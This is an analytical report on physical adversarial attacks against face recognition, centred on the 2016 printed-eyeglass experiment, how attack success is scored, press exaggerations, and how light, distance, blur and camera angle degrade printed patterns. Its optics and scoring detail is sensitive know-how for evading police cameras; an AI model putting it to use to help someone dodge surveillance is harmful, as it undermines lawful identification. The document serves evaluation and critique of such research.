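# How laboratory lighting, distance and pose limit what tests of face recognition attacks show about street surveillance

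## How street face recognition works and how attacks on it are scored

Face recognition software calculates how closely a face in a camera image resembles those in stored photographs. Police in England and Wales use it live in public places, where a camera on a van or lamppost films passers-by and the software checks each face against a list of wanted people. At least 13 forces have used such systems, according to the UK government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

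Since 2016, researchers have published physical attacks on face recognition software, which mislead it by changing a person's appearance or lighting rather than the image file. Typical attacks use printed glasses, stickers or projected light. The papers often mention surveillance, but most of the measurements were made indoors. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 studies with laboratory tests, in which the researchers controlled conditions such as light, camera position and distance. It cites four with uncontrolled tests, and its examples of these are unlocking phones and using apps such as Alipay. How well an indoor success rate applies to a street depends on what happens to an image between the lens and the alert, and on how the researchers counted successes.

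### From the camera to the alert

A live system begins with a video camera. Poor light leaves noise in the image and hard shadows on the face. Distance determines how many pixels the face covers, which engineers often measure by the number of pixels between the eyes, called the inter-eye distance. Movement adds blur, and video compression removes more detail. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) therefore separates a camera's field of view from its "zone of recognition", the smaller space in which faces are sharp and large enough to use.

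Software then looks for faces in each frame. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017), a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran many companies' algorithms on the same 20 hours of video from a transport terminus. The algorithms produced between 8 and 150 detections a minute, while the more accurate ones produced 10 to 15. Small faces, turned heads and uneven light all cause detection errors, and a face that the detector misses in every frame never reaches the later steps.

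The software then tracks each person by linking their detections from frame to frame. Blur or a taller person walking in front can break a track. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes the current NIST tests, in which the software may choose the most recognisable images from a track before it extracts any features. An attack that works in most frames can still fail in the frames the software selects.

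The software then aligns the face by locating five points (the eye centres, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and rotating, scaling and shifting the image until they fit a standard template. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) describes a template of 112 by 112 pixels used for every recognition model in its benchmark. Alignment can straighten a tilted head, but it cannot recover the far cheek of a turned one, which is not in the picture. It also shrinks a close face 300 pixels wide and enlarges a distant one 40 pixels wide to fit the same template, but enlarging a face does not restore the detail lost to distance.

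An attack pattern goes through the same resampling, which can greatly affect whether the attack succeeds. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured this effect for digital attacks, which alter the image file. Most of the published evaluations they examined had shrunk the whole photograph, or a rough box around the face, to the model's input size. When they sent the same altered files through detection, alignment and cropping instead, the success rate of one standard attack fell from 54.8% to about 24%. The success rate of another attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. These figures do not apply to printed glasses, but they show that an attack's reported success can depend heavily on preprocessing.

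A neural network now converts the crop into a vector, a list of numbers that police guidance calls a biometric template. In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, the vector has 512 numbers. The usual similarity score for two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. In *UFPR-PEs*, sharp frontal photographs gave scores that separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs almost perfectly. With low resolution, heavy occlusion and profile views, same-person scores dropped so far that the two groups' scores largely overlapped. This happened without any attack, so a dodging test in poor conditions needs a comparison with the same people in the same conditions without the attack.

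Finally, the system compares the vector with those of the reference photos on its watchlist and keeps the best match. If that match's score exceeds the match threshold, the system sends an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses. Pose and light matter again here because the reference is often a custody photograph, taken face-on in even indoor light.

An officer then compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. This check can catch an attacker whom the software has mistaken for somebody else, but not a listed person whom the software has missed, because the officer gets no alert.

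### What the attacker wants and knows

Dodging is an attack meant to stop the software recognising the wearer as themselves. Impersonation is meant to make it recognise the wearer as one chosen other person, which is usually harder because no other wrong match will do. Papers are not always consistent about what counts as dodging. Wang and colleagues describe it sometimes as the software recognising no identity and sometimes as the software choosing any identity except the right one. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) write of avoiding "detection", although their experiments measure recognition. On a street, the software would raise no alert if it recognised no identity, but might raise one under the wrong name if it chose another identity.

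In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the internals of the recognition model and can use them to compute a pattern. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but, as Wang and colleagues describe it, can submit images and observe the outputs, and often designs the pattern on a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the target. A person walking past a police camera has even less access, because they do not normally see a similarity score and cannot keep trying until it falls.

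### A watchlist or a fixed set of people

A street system has to determine which person on a watchlist a passer-by matches, if any. NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* page describes the task as having to "correctly identify or ignore persons" in video. The correct result is usually to ignore the person, because few passers-by are on the watchlist.

Many attack experiments use an easier task. The model must assign every image to one of a fixed set of people, sometimes only a handful, as in the 2016 experiment with printed eyeglass frames. Grother and colleagues criticised face identification research in general for this practice. They observed that in criminal justice it amounts to assuming that the police have already arrested and photographed everybody. It also leaves false alarms unmeasured, because the test includes no one from outside the set.

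With a fixed set of people and no threshold, dodging succeeds only if another person scores higher than the wearer. With a threshold, dodging also succeeds when the wearer is still the closest match but scores too low for an alert, so dodging can be easier on the street. Impersonation becomes harder, because the target must score above the threshold as well as higher than the other candidates.

The threshold also affects an attack's score. If it is too low, dodging looks less successful than it is and impersonation looks more successful. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of thirteen published methods for protecting photographs used the same four thresholds, regardless of how they preprocessed the images. On whole photographs, those thresholds accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of different-person pairs instead of the intended 1%. When the researchers reran one published impersonation method with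 a corrected threshold, its success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

### Counting images and counting walks

The standard measure in attack papers is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reached its goal. An attempt is usually a single image. Borsukiewicz and colleagues, for instance, tested painted face patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 photos, an average of 56 per person. Photos of one person in one session resemble each other, so for judging how well a pattern works across different faces, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 1,120.

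Tests of live systems count something else. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product for British police, uses the recognition opportunity: one walk by one person through the area the camera covers, facing towards it. The software may log several appearances during a walk, because someone blocks the view for a moment or because two cameras film the same stretch of pavement. The evaluators merge these into one. Two rates follow:

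- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of recognition opportunities by people on the watchlist in which the system returns the right person. NIST reports the complement, the miss rate.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of recognition opportunities by people not on the watchlist that return a match.

Both rates depend on the threshold, and FPIR also depends heavily on the length of the list. When FPIR is small, the National Physical Laboratory treats it as proportional to the number of photos on the list, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts.

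An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A woman is on a list with two men. She walks past a camera four times wearing patterned glasses, and the system keeps five images from each walk. The match threshold is 0.40.

| Walk | Images | Images in which she is the closest match | Images in which she also scores above 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
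| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 5 |

A researcher who ignores the threshold and counts images finds the wrong name on 8 of 20, a dodging success rate of 40%. With the threshold, the system fails to identify her in 15 of the 20 images, and the rate is 75%. If the researcher counts walks instead, and one good image is enough for an alert, she escapes only on the fourth walk, so the attack success rate is 25% and the TPIR is 75%. Without the threshold, she doesn't escape on any walk. Suppose the glasses were also meant to make her pass for one of the men, who was the closest match in six images but never scored above 0.35. Impersonation then succeeded in 30% of images without the threshold and in none with it. If the system would have missed her on the fourth walk even with a bare face, the glasses didn't help her escape on any walk.

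In its video tests, NIST counts a system as successful if it correctly matches a person at least once. In an illustration by Hom and colleagues, the software splits the footage of one woman into three tracks. In two of them, it ranks somebody else first. In the third, her score of 4.498 exceeds the threshold of 4.0, so NIST records a success for the system.

Other systems require matches in several frames before raising an alert. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, filmed 30 people walking along a corridor in various face masks and counted a person as identified only if 7 frames in a window of 10 matched. Their control masks, which carried no computed attack pattern, stopped recognition in roughly 45% to 72% of the frames with a detected face, but none kept more than 5 of the 30 people from being identified. The matching frames presumably came in runs, perhaps as people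 neared the camera. By contrast, the system recognised wearers of the fabric version of the attack mask in only 5.72% of frames and identified only one of the 30.

Studies also disagree on how to count undetected faces. Zolfi and colleagues left frames with no detected face out of their frame-by-frame rate. Parlayıcı and colleagues counted an undetected face as a success for the attack. The National Physical Laboratory kept a separate log of its volunteers' walks, so that a walk in which the software detected no face still counted as an opportunity.

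### The access gate and the street

Much of the laboratory work tests conditions more like those at an access gate than on a street. At a passport gate, the traveller wants the system to work and stands still for it. The list sizes below come from the applications that Grother and colleagues tabulated and the watchlists that the National Physical Laboratory considered close to police use.

| | Cooperative access gate | Street camera |
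|---|---|---|
| Distance | Short, nearly the same for everyone | Changes with every step |
| Light | Under the operator's control | Sun, shadow, glare, rain, dusk |
| Pose | Facing the camera | Often turned or looking down; camera usually above head height |
| Number of images | One or a few, of a person standing still | Many frames from one walk, sometimes from two cameras |
| Size of list | One passport photo, or up to about 10,000 members | About 100 to 18,000 photos |

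Small differences in camera height can matter, depending on the algorithm. Grother and colleagues compared cameras mounted at 1.83 and 2.44 metres in a queue at a sports arena. One algorithm's miss rate rose from 43% at the lower height to 63% at the higher one, while the best algorithm's miss rate rose only from 13% to 15%.

Attackers also have different aims in the two settings. Nearly everyone at a gate is entitled to pass, so an intruder has to impersonate one of them, and dodging recognition only keeps the gate shut. On a street, almost nobody is on the watchlist, so the operator needs a strict threshold to keep false alerts manageable, and a wanted person gains by dodging. A laboratory test of impersonation at a desk is therefore weak evidence about dodging, the attack that matters most outdoors.

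Face recognition has become much more accurate when no one is attacking it. Hom and colleagues report that, with 48,000 people enrolled, the best miss rate fell from 9% in the 2015 tests to 0% in 2024 at a boarding gate, and from 35% to 5% in a concourse. NIST did not test deliberate evasion in either round.

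## The 2016 eyeglass-frame experiment and the limits its authors stated

In October 2016, at a computer security conference in Vienna, three researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and one from the University of North Carolina presented eyeglass frames with a printed pattern that made face recognition software misidentify the wearer. Their paper, *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues), tested both dodging and impersonation, with three of the four authors wearing the frames. *Face De-Identification*, a 2026 survey by Wei, Yu and Zhao of ways to hide a face from software, credited the frames with having "established the foundational paradigm" for physical attacks on face recognition. Tests of hats, stickers and masks followed. In many of the later tests, as in the first, researchers computed a pattern, printed it, had someone wear it indoors and counted the photos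 in which it worked.

### Three wearers in one room

The test needed software trained to recognise the wearers, because otherwise there would be no recognition for them to evade. The team started from a published neural network that recognised 2,622 celebrities, replaced its final part and trained the new part on about 40 photos per person. One resulting model recognised ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other recognised 140 celebrities and the three authors who would wear the frames, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer. Michael Reiter, the fourth author, worked too far away to take part. On ordinary photos not used in training, the ten-person model identified the right person 97.43% of the time and the 143-person model 96.75%.

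In the fixed-set task described earlier, a model gives each person it was trained to recognize a probability of being the person in the photo. These probabilities add up to 1, and the model's answer is the person with the highest probability.

The three wearers stood a fixed distance from a Canon camera in a room without exterior windows, which prevented large changes in the light. They kept a neutral expression and changed their pose slightly from photo to photo. The paper gives neither the distance in metres nor the light in lux, so nobody can compare these conditions exactly with those at a street camera. The researchers photographed each wearer in five sessions, taking 30 to 50 photos in each. The wearers had no printed frames on in the first session, wore frames for dodging in the next two (one session per model) and wore frames for impersonation in the last two. The researchers picked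 the impersonation targets at random from the people each model was trained to recognize.

This was a white-box attack, meaning the researchers had full access to the model when they computed each pattern. They looked for colours that would mislead the model on a set of photos of the wearer, so that the pattern would not depend on one exact pose. They also favoured gradual colour changes, which a camera captures better than abrupt ones, and colours that a printer can reproduce. During the computation they moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, because glasses shift on a face. They did not simulate changes in light or distance.

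The team designed the frames using photos from the first session, then tested them on new photos taken under the same conditions, in the same room and at the same distance. Someone preparing for a street camera would have to design a pattern without knowing how bright the day would be or how far they would be from the camera.

### Results person by person

Without the printed frames, the models recognised all three people in every photo, with an average probability above 0.85. The table gives the results with the frames, as shares of the photos in a session.

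| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
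| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked in nearly every photo, except when Sharif tried to evade the ten-person model. That model recognised him every time he wore frames of the normal size, which covered about 6% of the face image. His success rate reached 80% only after the team enlarged the frames to 10% of the image, which made them more conspicuous. The authors suspected that the model associated glasses with Sharif, because he was the only one of the ten people who wore them in the training photos.

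If they were right, another row of the table becomes harder to interpret. Bhagavatula's target in the ten-person model was Sharif. Any pair of glasses might have pushed the model towards him, so part of her 88% may be due to the glasses rather than the pattern. A session with plain frames would have helped to separate the two effects, but none of the five sessions used them. The dodging results also lack this comparison, which matters because frames of any colour hide part of the face. When the team tried dodging on image files with Face++, a commercial face recognition service, randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several photos.

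The lack of a control matters much less for the most successful impersonations. Ordinary glasses would be very unlikely to make a model that distinguishes 143 people classify Bauer as John Malkovich in every photo, with an average probability of 0.99. That result and Sharif's impersonation of Carson Daly are the experiment's clearest evidence that the printed pattern itself caused the misidentifications.

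The last column of the table shows the results when the operator ignores any answer below a minimum probability, which is a match threshold applied to a probability instead of a similarity score. The authors chose 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger one. At those settings, the models still accepted about 92% of correct identifications on ordinary photos and made few or no false ones. Bauer passed as Milla Jovovich in 16 of 33 photos with the threshold, down from 29 without it. Sharif had passed as Clive Owen in 5 of 31 photos and Bhagavatula as Colin Powell in 6 of 37, but neither succeeded in any with the threshold.

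Dodging, by contrast, is easier with a threshold. The authors counted dodging successes without one, so the published rates are conservative in this one respect. The main weakness of the rates is that they come from three people, far too few to show how often the frames would work for anybody else.

### Digital results and the printing problem

The team had also run eight experiments on image files, each using 10 or 20 people and three photos per person. When the attacker could change any pixel of the face, dodging and impersonation both succeeded in every attempt against the original 2,622-person network. When the attacker could change only the glasses in the picture, dodging succeeded every time against all three models. Impersonation succeeded every time against the two smaller models and in 91.67% of attempts against the large one. The team suggested that in a model with thousands of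 people, other identities may lie between the attacker and the target.

Impersonation success rates therefore ranged from 92% to 100% in the digital experiments and from 16% to 100% in the physical ones. Printing and photographing the frames is only one possible reason for the gap. The physical frames also had to work across many photos and use smooth, printable colours, and the two sets of experiments involved different people and targets. Still, the digital figures are clearly too high as estimates of how often the attack works outside the computer.

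The team did not print the whole-face changes. These altered each pixel of the face by an average of 1.7, presumably in levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, although the authors give no unit. People probably could not see so small a change. When the team tested how accurately it could reproduce a pattern on paper, the average error per pixel after printing and scanning was 22.9, more than 13 times as large as the change, with a standard deviation of 38.22. A pixel that should be two levels brighter may come out 20 levels darker. The authors concluded that even if an attacker somehow put such a pattern on a face, it would be unlikely to deceive the system.

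The researchers based this argument on two averages and did not test it by printing a whole-face pattern. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that subtle changes can survive printing. They altered photographs of objects by at most 16 levels per pixel, printed them with an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor light. They took no special steps to help the changes survive, yet a large fraction of the altered pictures still misled the classifier. One likely reason is that random noise affects neural networks much less than changes computed to mislead them, so a large printing error does not necessarily cancel a small computed change.

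However, their pictures were flat sheets, and the camera pointed almost straight at them. A face is curved and moves, and Sharif and colleagues doubted that anyone could alter its skin exactly as the computation requires. This obstacle is a stronger reason than the printing error to discount whole-face results. Frames avoid both problems because they are a separate object and the attacker can change their few pixels by a large amount. The camera still has to capture the pattern, though, and according to Wei and colleagues, attack patterns lose much of their success after realistic capture if their designers have not modelled the camera's image processing, as happened with early printed patches.

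### Attacks tested only on image files

One of the experiment's best-known results, the attack on the Face++ recognition service, used digitally added glasses rather than printed ones. The researchers had no access to the service's internals. They used it to train a ten-person model on the same photos as their own model, then repeatedly submitted pictures with the added glasses, adjusting the colours according to the answers. All four attempted impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. The method also depends on seeing the service's confidence scores for its three best candidates, which a passer-by cannot do with a police camera.

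The team also evaded face detection by the Viola-Jones detector, the most popular one at the time. By altering pixels of the face, they hid the faces in 19 of 20 frontal photos. After digitally adding accessories such as a wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses, they hid all 20 with much smaller changes. This attack would be very useful to a wanted person on a street, but the team left the physical version to future work, so the experiment does not measure evasion of detection in front of a camera. Current recognition systems also typically use newer detectors, such as RetinaFace.

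### The limits the authors stated

Sharif and his colleagues acknowledged that their imaging conditions were "narrower than can be encountered in practice". They planned to investigate harder settings, such as street surveillance, where an attacker may be unable to control the lighting or her distance from the camera. Sharif repeated the limitation in his 2019 thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, and cited a follow-up in which the group had varied the light. The team had not yet asked anyone about the frames' appearance when the 2016 paper was written, so it left open whether bystanders would notice them.

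Two of the impersonations worked about one time in six. "Accessorize to a Crime" says this rate may be enough against an access-control system that allows unlimited attempts, but may not be enough in surveillance. An intruder at a door can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Even this applies only to a system without a threshold, because neither impersonation ever succeeded under the thresholds set in the paper.

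A single failure can be enough to identify someone evading a street camera, whereas someone trying to get through a door controlled by face recognition may need only one success. In his 2019 lecture slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bauer imagined an attack that fools the software in 90% of video frames. He expected it to succeed every time against a laptop's face logon and never to protect a person at a political protest. He labelled this "unhappy speculation", and it assumes that one or a few recognised frames are enough for an identification. On that assumption, even the success rates of 80% for Sharif and 97.22% for Bhagavatula in the ten-person model could leave the wearer identified during a walk of several hundred frames.

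"Accessorize to a Crime" argues that its test conditions were realistic for some uses of face recognition, such as access control inside a building. This is fair for light, distance and pose. The team also tested impersonation, the attack an intruder at a gate would need, with a minimum score for accepting a match. Of the six attempts, two succeeded in all photos, one in about half, one in about three-quarters, and two in none. These results give an operator whose recognition model has leaked good reason to worry.

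The defence does not cover how much an attacker must know about the model. Few intruders would have a copy of it. *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing attacks on face recognition, found that for attackers without a copy, accurate knowledge of the target network's architecture mattered significantly more than knowledge of its training data. In the physical tests of the frames, the attacker had both, along with every internal setting of the model.

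The introduction to "Accessorize to a Crime" makes broader claims than the experiment supports. It mentions misleading several distant surveillance systems at once, and describes the attacks as "a realistic and practical threat" to systems already in use or easy to deploy. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a printed pattern, computed with full knowledge of a model, can mislead that model in photo after photo under the indoor conditions the pattern was designed for. This was new and important in 2016 because earlier attacks of this kind on face recognition had mostly assumed that the attacker controlled the image file.

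Street surveillance differs from the 2016 experiment in software as well as in light and distance. The 2016 models had a final layer trained to tell particular people apart, whereas a watchlist system compares vectors. The team computed the frames to mislead that layer. It is unknown how the frames would have affected similarity scores against a custody photo, or how often they would have worked on a list with thousands of faces.

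### How the press reported it

Many early reports led with a success rate of 100%. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face* (2016), a republished Quartz article, opened by saying that the frames had made "commercial-grade facial recognition software" identify the wrong person "with up to 100 percent success rates". The only commercial software in the study was Face++, and the article said further down that this test was digital and that the rate could be lower in the real world. It also described the printed frames as a simulation of entering a guarded building, which matches the authors' defence. It did not mention their warning about lighting and distance, and it listed Colin Powell among the people whose faces the team had "stolen", although that impersonation failed in five photos out of six.

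The figure spread quickly. Boing Boing (2016) repeated "up to 100% success" and listed Alibaba's "smile to pay" system among the software the frames had fooled. The researchers had not tested that system, which was connected to their work because Alibaba used Face++. Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* repeated the rate and the caveat about digital testing but, like Boing Boing, left out the caveat about lighting and distance.

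Motherboard reported a 90% success rate against Face++, and Identity Week's *glasses confuse face recognition* gave "around 90 per cent". The study contains no such figure for Face++. It probably comes from the 87.87% and 88% that Bauer and Bhagavatula achieved against the laboratory's own ten-person model. Motherboard quoted Sharif on slightly different camera angles and changes of expression but left out the limitation about street conditions. Identity Week did report how rarely Sharif passed as Clive Owen.

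Digital Trends' *Stolen identity* contained both the largest overstatement and the clearest caveat. It reported that the glasses had concealed the wearer's identity "in 100 percent of the tests", which overlooks Sharif's result in the ten-person model. It also presented 87.87% as the computer's confidence that Bauer was Milla Jovovich. That number is the share of photos in which the model chose her, while the average probability it gave her was 0.78. The article's last paragraph, however, mentioned that further research was needed with different distances and lighting.

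NPR's short radio item *Researchers Develop Glasses Frames That Fool Facial Recognition Technology* (2016) reported that, according to the researchers, the pattern "only works in limited security systems". It did not explain the limits or give a success rate.

Specialists have also simplified the result. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) says the frame "easily deceives face recognition", but later, when introducing the group's next paper, says more cautiously that the frame did so "to some extent".

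## What lighting, distance and pose do to an attack pattern before the software sees it

The 2016 team expected that an attacker on a street might have no control over the light or her distance from the camera. Basic optics gives a rough estimate of how much light, distance and viewing angle change a printed pattern before software processes it. *AdvScene* (2026), a method for testing printed patches in reconstructions of real places, treats distance, viewing angle and camera position as "first-order deployment variables", which determine how many pixels a patch occupies, how distorted it looks and how much of it is in view. The method covers flat patches in mostly static scenes, a simpler case than the face of a person walking past.

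Poor lighting, long distance and an angled pose degrade the image of the face as well as the attack pattern, so a bad image can hide a wanted person without any attack. Whether these conditions help or hurt an attacker therefore depends on whether the pattern or the face degrades faster, and on whether the attacker wants to avoid recognition or impersonate someone else.

### Distance and the number of pixels

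A camera spreads a fixed number of pixels over a scene that gets wider with distance:

pixels per metre = image width in pixels / (2 × distance × tan(half the field of view))

The width of the scene a camera captures depends on its distance from the face and its field of view, the horizontal angle that the lens takes in. At half a metre, a webcam with a 65° field of view covers a width of 0.64 metres. With a common video frame 1,920 pixels wide, that gives about 3,000 pixels per metre. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), a guide from a US organisation for forensic science standards, says adult eyes are typically 6.4 cm apart, so the webcam puts about 193 pixels between them. A street camera with the same frame width and a 30° field of view covers 5.4 metres at a distance of 10 metres, which leaves 358 pixels per metre and about 23 pixels between the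 eyes.

That eightfold drop overstates how much detail the recognition model loses, because alignment resizes every face to fit the same small template. In *face align*, a copy of the alignment code from the open-source InsightFace project, the eyes in the 112-pixel template are 35.2 pixels apart. The software shrinks the webcam's face more than fivefold to fit, which discards most of the extra detail gained from being close to the camera. In the street camera example, the eyes are 35 pixels apart at about 6.5 metres. The model loses detail only when the face is farther away than that, and at 10 metres the face still has about two-thirds of the template's resolution.

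| View of the face | Pixels between the eyes | Width of face per pixel | Narrowest pair of stripes that can register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam, 0.5 m, 65° view | 193 | 0.33 mm | 0.7 mm |
| OSAC's upper figure | 128 | 0.5 mm | 1 mm |
| OSAC's lower figure | 64 | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| 112-pixel template | 35 | 1.8 mm | 3.6 mm |
| Street camera, 10 m, 30° view | 23 | 2.8 mm | 5.6 mm |

Recognition seems to need little more detail than the template holds. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* found that shrinking good still photographs to 112 pixels produced vectors with a cosine similarity to those of the originals above 0.99 for all but one model, and 0.90 for that one. But the 6.5-metre figure assumes that every camera pixel holds real detail. Imperfect focus, noise and compression break that assumption, so in practice the loss begins nearer the camera.

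This may be why OSAC asks for more. Its guide reports that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and that poor conditions may require the higher end of that range. The example camera captures 64 pixels between the eyes only when the face is within about 3.6 metres. A lens with a field of view of about 11° would do this at 10 metres, but would cover a strip only 1.9 metres wide. Distance in metres therefore means little without the lens and the image size, and a test at 10 metres with a zoom lens can be easier than one at 5 metres with a wide lens. The number of pixels between the eyes is a better basis for comparing tests.

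### Why fine patterns disappear first

Each pixel records the average of the light that falls on it. A camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes to record a striped pattern. Narrower stripes either average out to a flat tone or appear as false, wider stripes, as when a finely striped shirt shimmers on television.

Contrast starts to fall before the stripes reach that limit. If one pixel covers a width *w* of the face and a pair of stripes has width *p*, averaging leaves this share of the contrast:

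remaining contrast = sin(π*w*/*p*) / (π*w*/*p*)

At 10 metres in the example, each pixel covers a width *w* of 2.8 mm on the pattern. Pairs of light and dark stripes keep 97% of their contrast if each pair is 20 mm wide, and 88% if it is 10 mm wide. They keep 64% at 5.6 mm, the limit of two pixels per pair.

An attack pattern depends on particular colours in particular places, so its effect on the model changes when neighbouring colours mix. This happens when the patch is farther away and when software resizes the picture. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe this mixing as a neglected weakness of printed patches. They were trying to hide people from software that detects whole bodies, and built their patches from larger areas of uniform colour so that less would be lost. In *AngleRoCL* (2025), another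 study of object detection, the success rate of patches without fine pattern detail rose slightly at the far distance, from 68.61% to 73.01%, while the rate for patches without distinctive shapes fell from 51.71% to 20.42%.

Coarse designs can therefore survive distance well, but a face has little room for them. The 2016 eyeglass frames covered about 6% of the face image, which would be about 750 pixels in a 112-pixel crop. At 10 metres, the street camera would record the same area with about 320 pixels. A rim 1 cm wide would be fewer than four pixels across, leaving room for at most one or two changes of colour.

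### Light, exposure and colour

Lux is the unit for the amount of light falling on a surface. The values below are rules of thumb for comparing settings. Actual levels vary several-fold with the weather, time of day and lamp spacing.

| Setting | Approximate light level |
|---|---|
| Pavement under street lamps at night | 5–20 lux |
| Living room in the evening | 50–200 lux |
| Office | 300–500 lux |
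| Outdoors under an overcast sky | 1,000–10,000 lux |
| Direct midday sun | up to about 100,000 lux |

Midday sunlight is at least 5,000 times as bright as the light on a lamplit pavement, but the camera adjusts its exposure, so a face at noon and a face at dusk can look about equally bright in the video. The light level matters mainly through the side effects of that adjustment. It also matters for attacks that add light, because a lamp that doubles the light on a face in an office adds almost nothing in full sun.

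Dim light mainly makes the picture noisier. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about the square root of the count, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. Noise hides faint, fine detail first, because errors partly cancel out across the many pixels in a larger patch of one colour. Cameras often smooth the picture to hide the noise, which removes more fine detail.

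Bright light causes clipping, which means that anything too bright for the camera is recorded at the highest pixel value, usually 255 in ordinary video. If two colours in a pattern are recorded at 120 and 200, doubling the light at the same exposure should raise them to 240 and 400, but the camera records 240 and 255. The difference between them shrinks from 80 to 15, and with slightly more light it disappears. Real cameras compress bright tones more gradually than this. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) deliberately overexposed its pictures by switching a camera to manual mode. Its patch, designed to suppress object detection, lost its effect as the image began to clip.

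Automatic exposure prevents much of this when the light is even. It works less well in low sun, when one side of a face may receive several times as much light as the other. If the camera exposes for the shaded cheek, the sunlit one clips. A shadow from a hat or brow also adds a strong, unplanned edge to the pattern, which correcting the overall brightness does not remove. OSAC advises operators to light faces evenly, avoid strong sunlight and use cameras with a wide dynamic range, which can record bright and dark areas together. These measures help recognition, but they also help the camera record an attack pattern more faithfully.

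Colour depends on the lamp as well as the ink. Blue ink looks dark under a yellowish street lamp because there is little blue light for it to reflect. White balance shifts the colours of the whole picture but cannot restore a colour the lamp never supplied. A camera that switches to infrared at night does not record visible colours.

Some attack designers correct for colour errors in advance. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested stickers worn on the forehead. They printed and photographed a colour chart, then trained a small network to predict how each colour would come out. In a comparison with three wearers trying to avoid recognition, the correction lowered the wearers' similarity to their own reference photos from 0.29 to 0.22, from 0.38 to 0.32 and from 0.19 to 0.16. Such a correction fits one combination of printer, camera and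 light, and a person on a street can choose the printer but not the camera or the light.

### Movement and viewing angle

Dim light also lengthens the exposure, which blurs anything that moves. A person walking across the view at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 cm during an exposure of 1/50 of a second. At 10 metres in the example, that is a smear of about 10 pixels, almost half the distance between the eyes. Vertical stripes narrower than the smear largely disappear, while horizontal ones remain. An exposure of 1/500 of a second would cut the smear to one pixel but let in only a tenth of the light.

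Blur depends as much on walking direction as on speed. Someone walking straight towards the camera also covers 2.8 cm in 1/50 of a second, but this enlarges their face in the image by only about 0.3%, which is far less than one pixel. Operators who point the camera along the flow of people therefore avoid most of the blur, except what the head's sway and bounce cause.

When a flat surface turns away from the camera, its apparent width shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle. It loses 13% of its width at 30°, 29% at 45° and half at 60°. At 10 metres, turning the head 45° reduces the distance between the eyes from 23 pixels to about 16. Because a face is curved, the effect varies across the pattern. If part of the pattern at one temple already faces 60° to the side, turning the head another 30° away puts that part edge-on to the camera and brings the opposite temple into better view.

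Alignment can straighten a tilted head but cannot undo a turn to the side. The code in *face align* also includes templates for turned faces, and the right-profile template places the eyes only about 6 pixels apart. The patch in *Breaking the Illusion* had no alignment step to straighten it. It still worked when tipped away from the camera by up to about 40°, but stopped working when rotated within the picture by more than 20°.

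A raised camera views a face from above, at an angle whose tangent is the camera's height above the face divided by the horizontal distance. For a camera 2.4 metres above the face, roughly lamppost height, the angle is about 13° at 10 metres, 22° at 6 metres and 31° at 4 metres. As people approach, their faces therefore fill more pixels but are seen less frontally. At 22°, an attack pattern appears only 7% shorter. Obstruction matters more, because a hat brim, a brow or the top of a glasses frame can hide the part of the pattern below it, and looking down at a phone increases the angle. OSAC recommends mounting cameras 1.83 to 2.44 metres above the ground. For eyes at 1.6 metres, the angle at 6 metres would then be only 2° to 8°.

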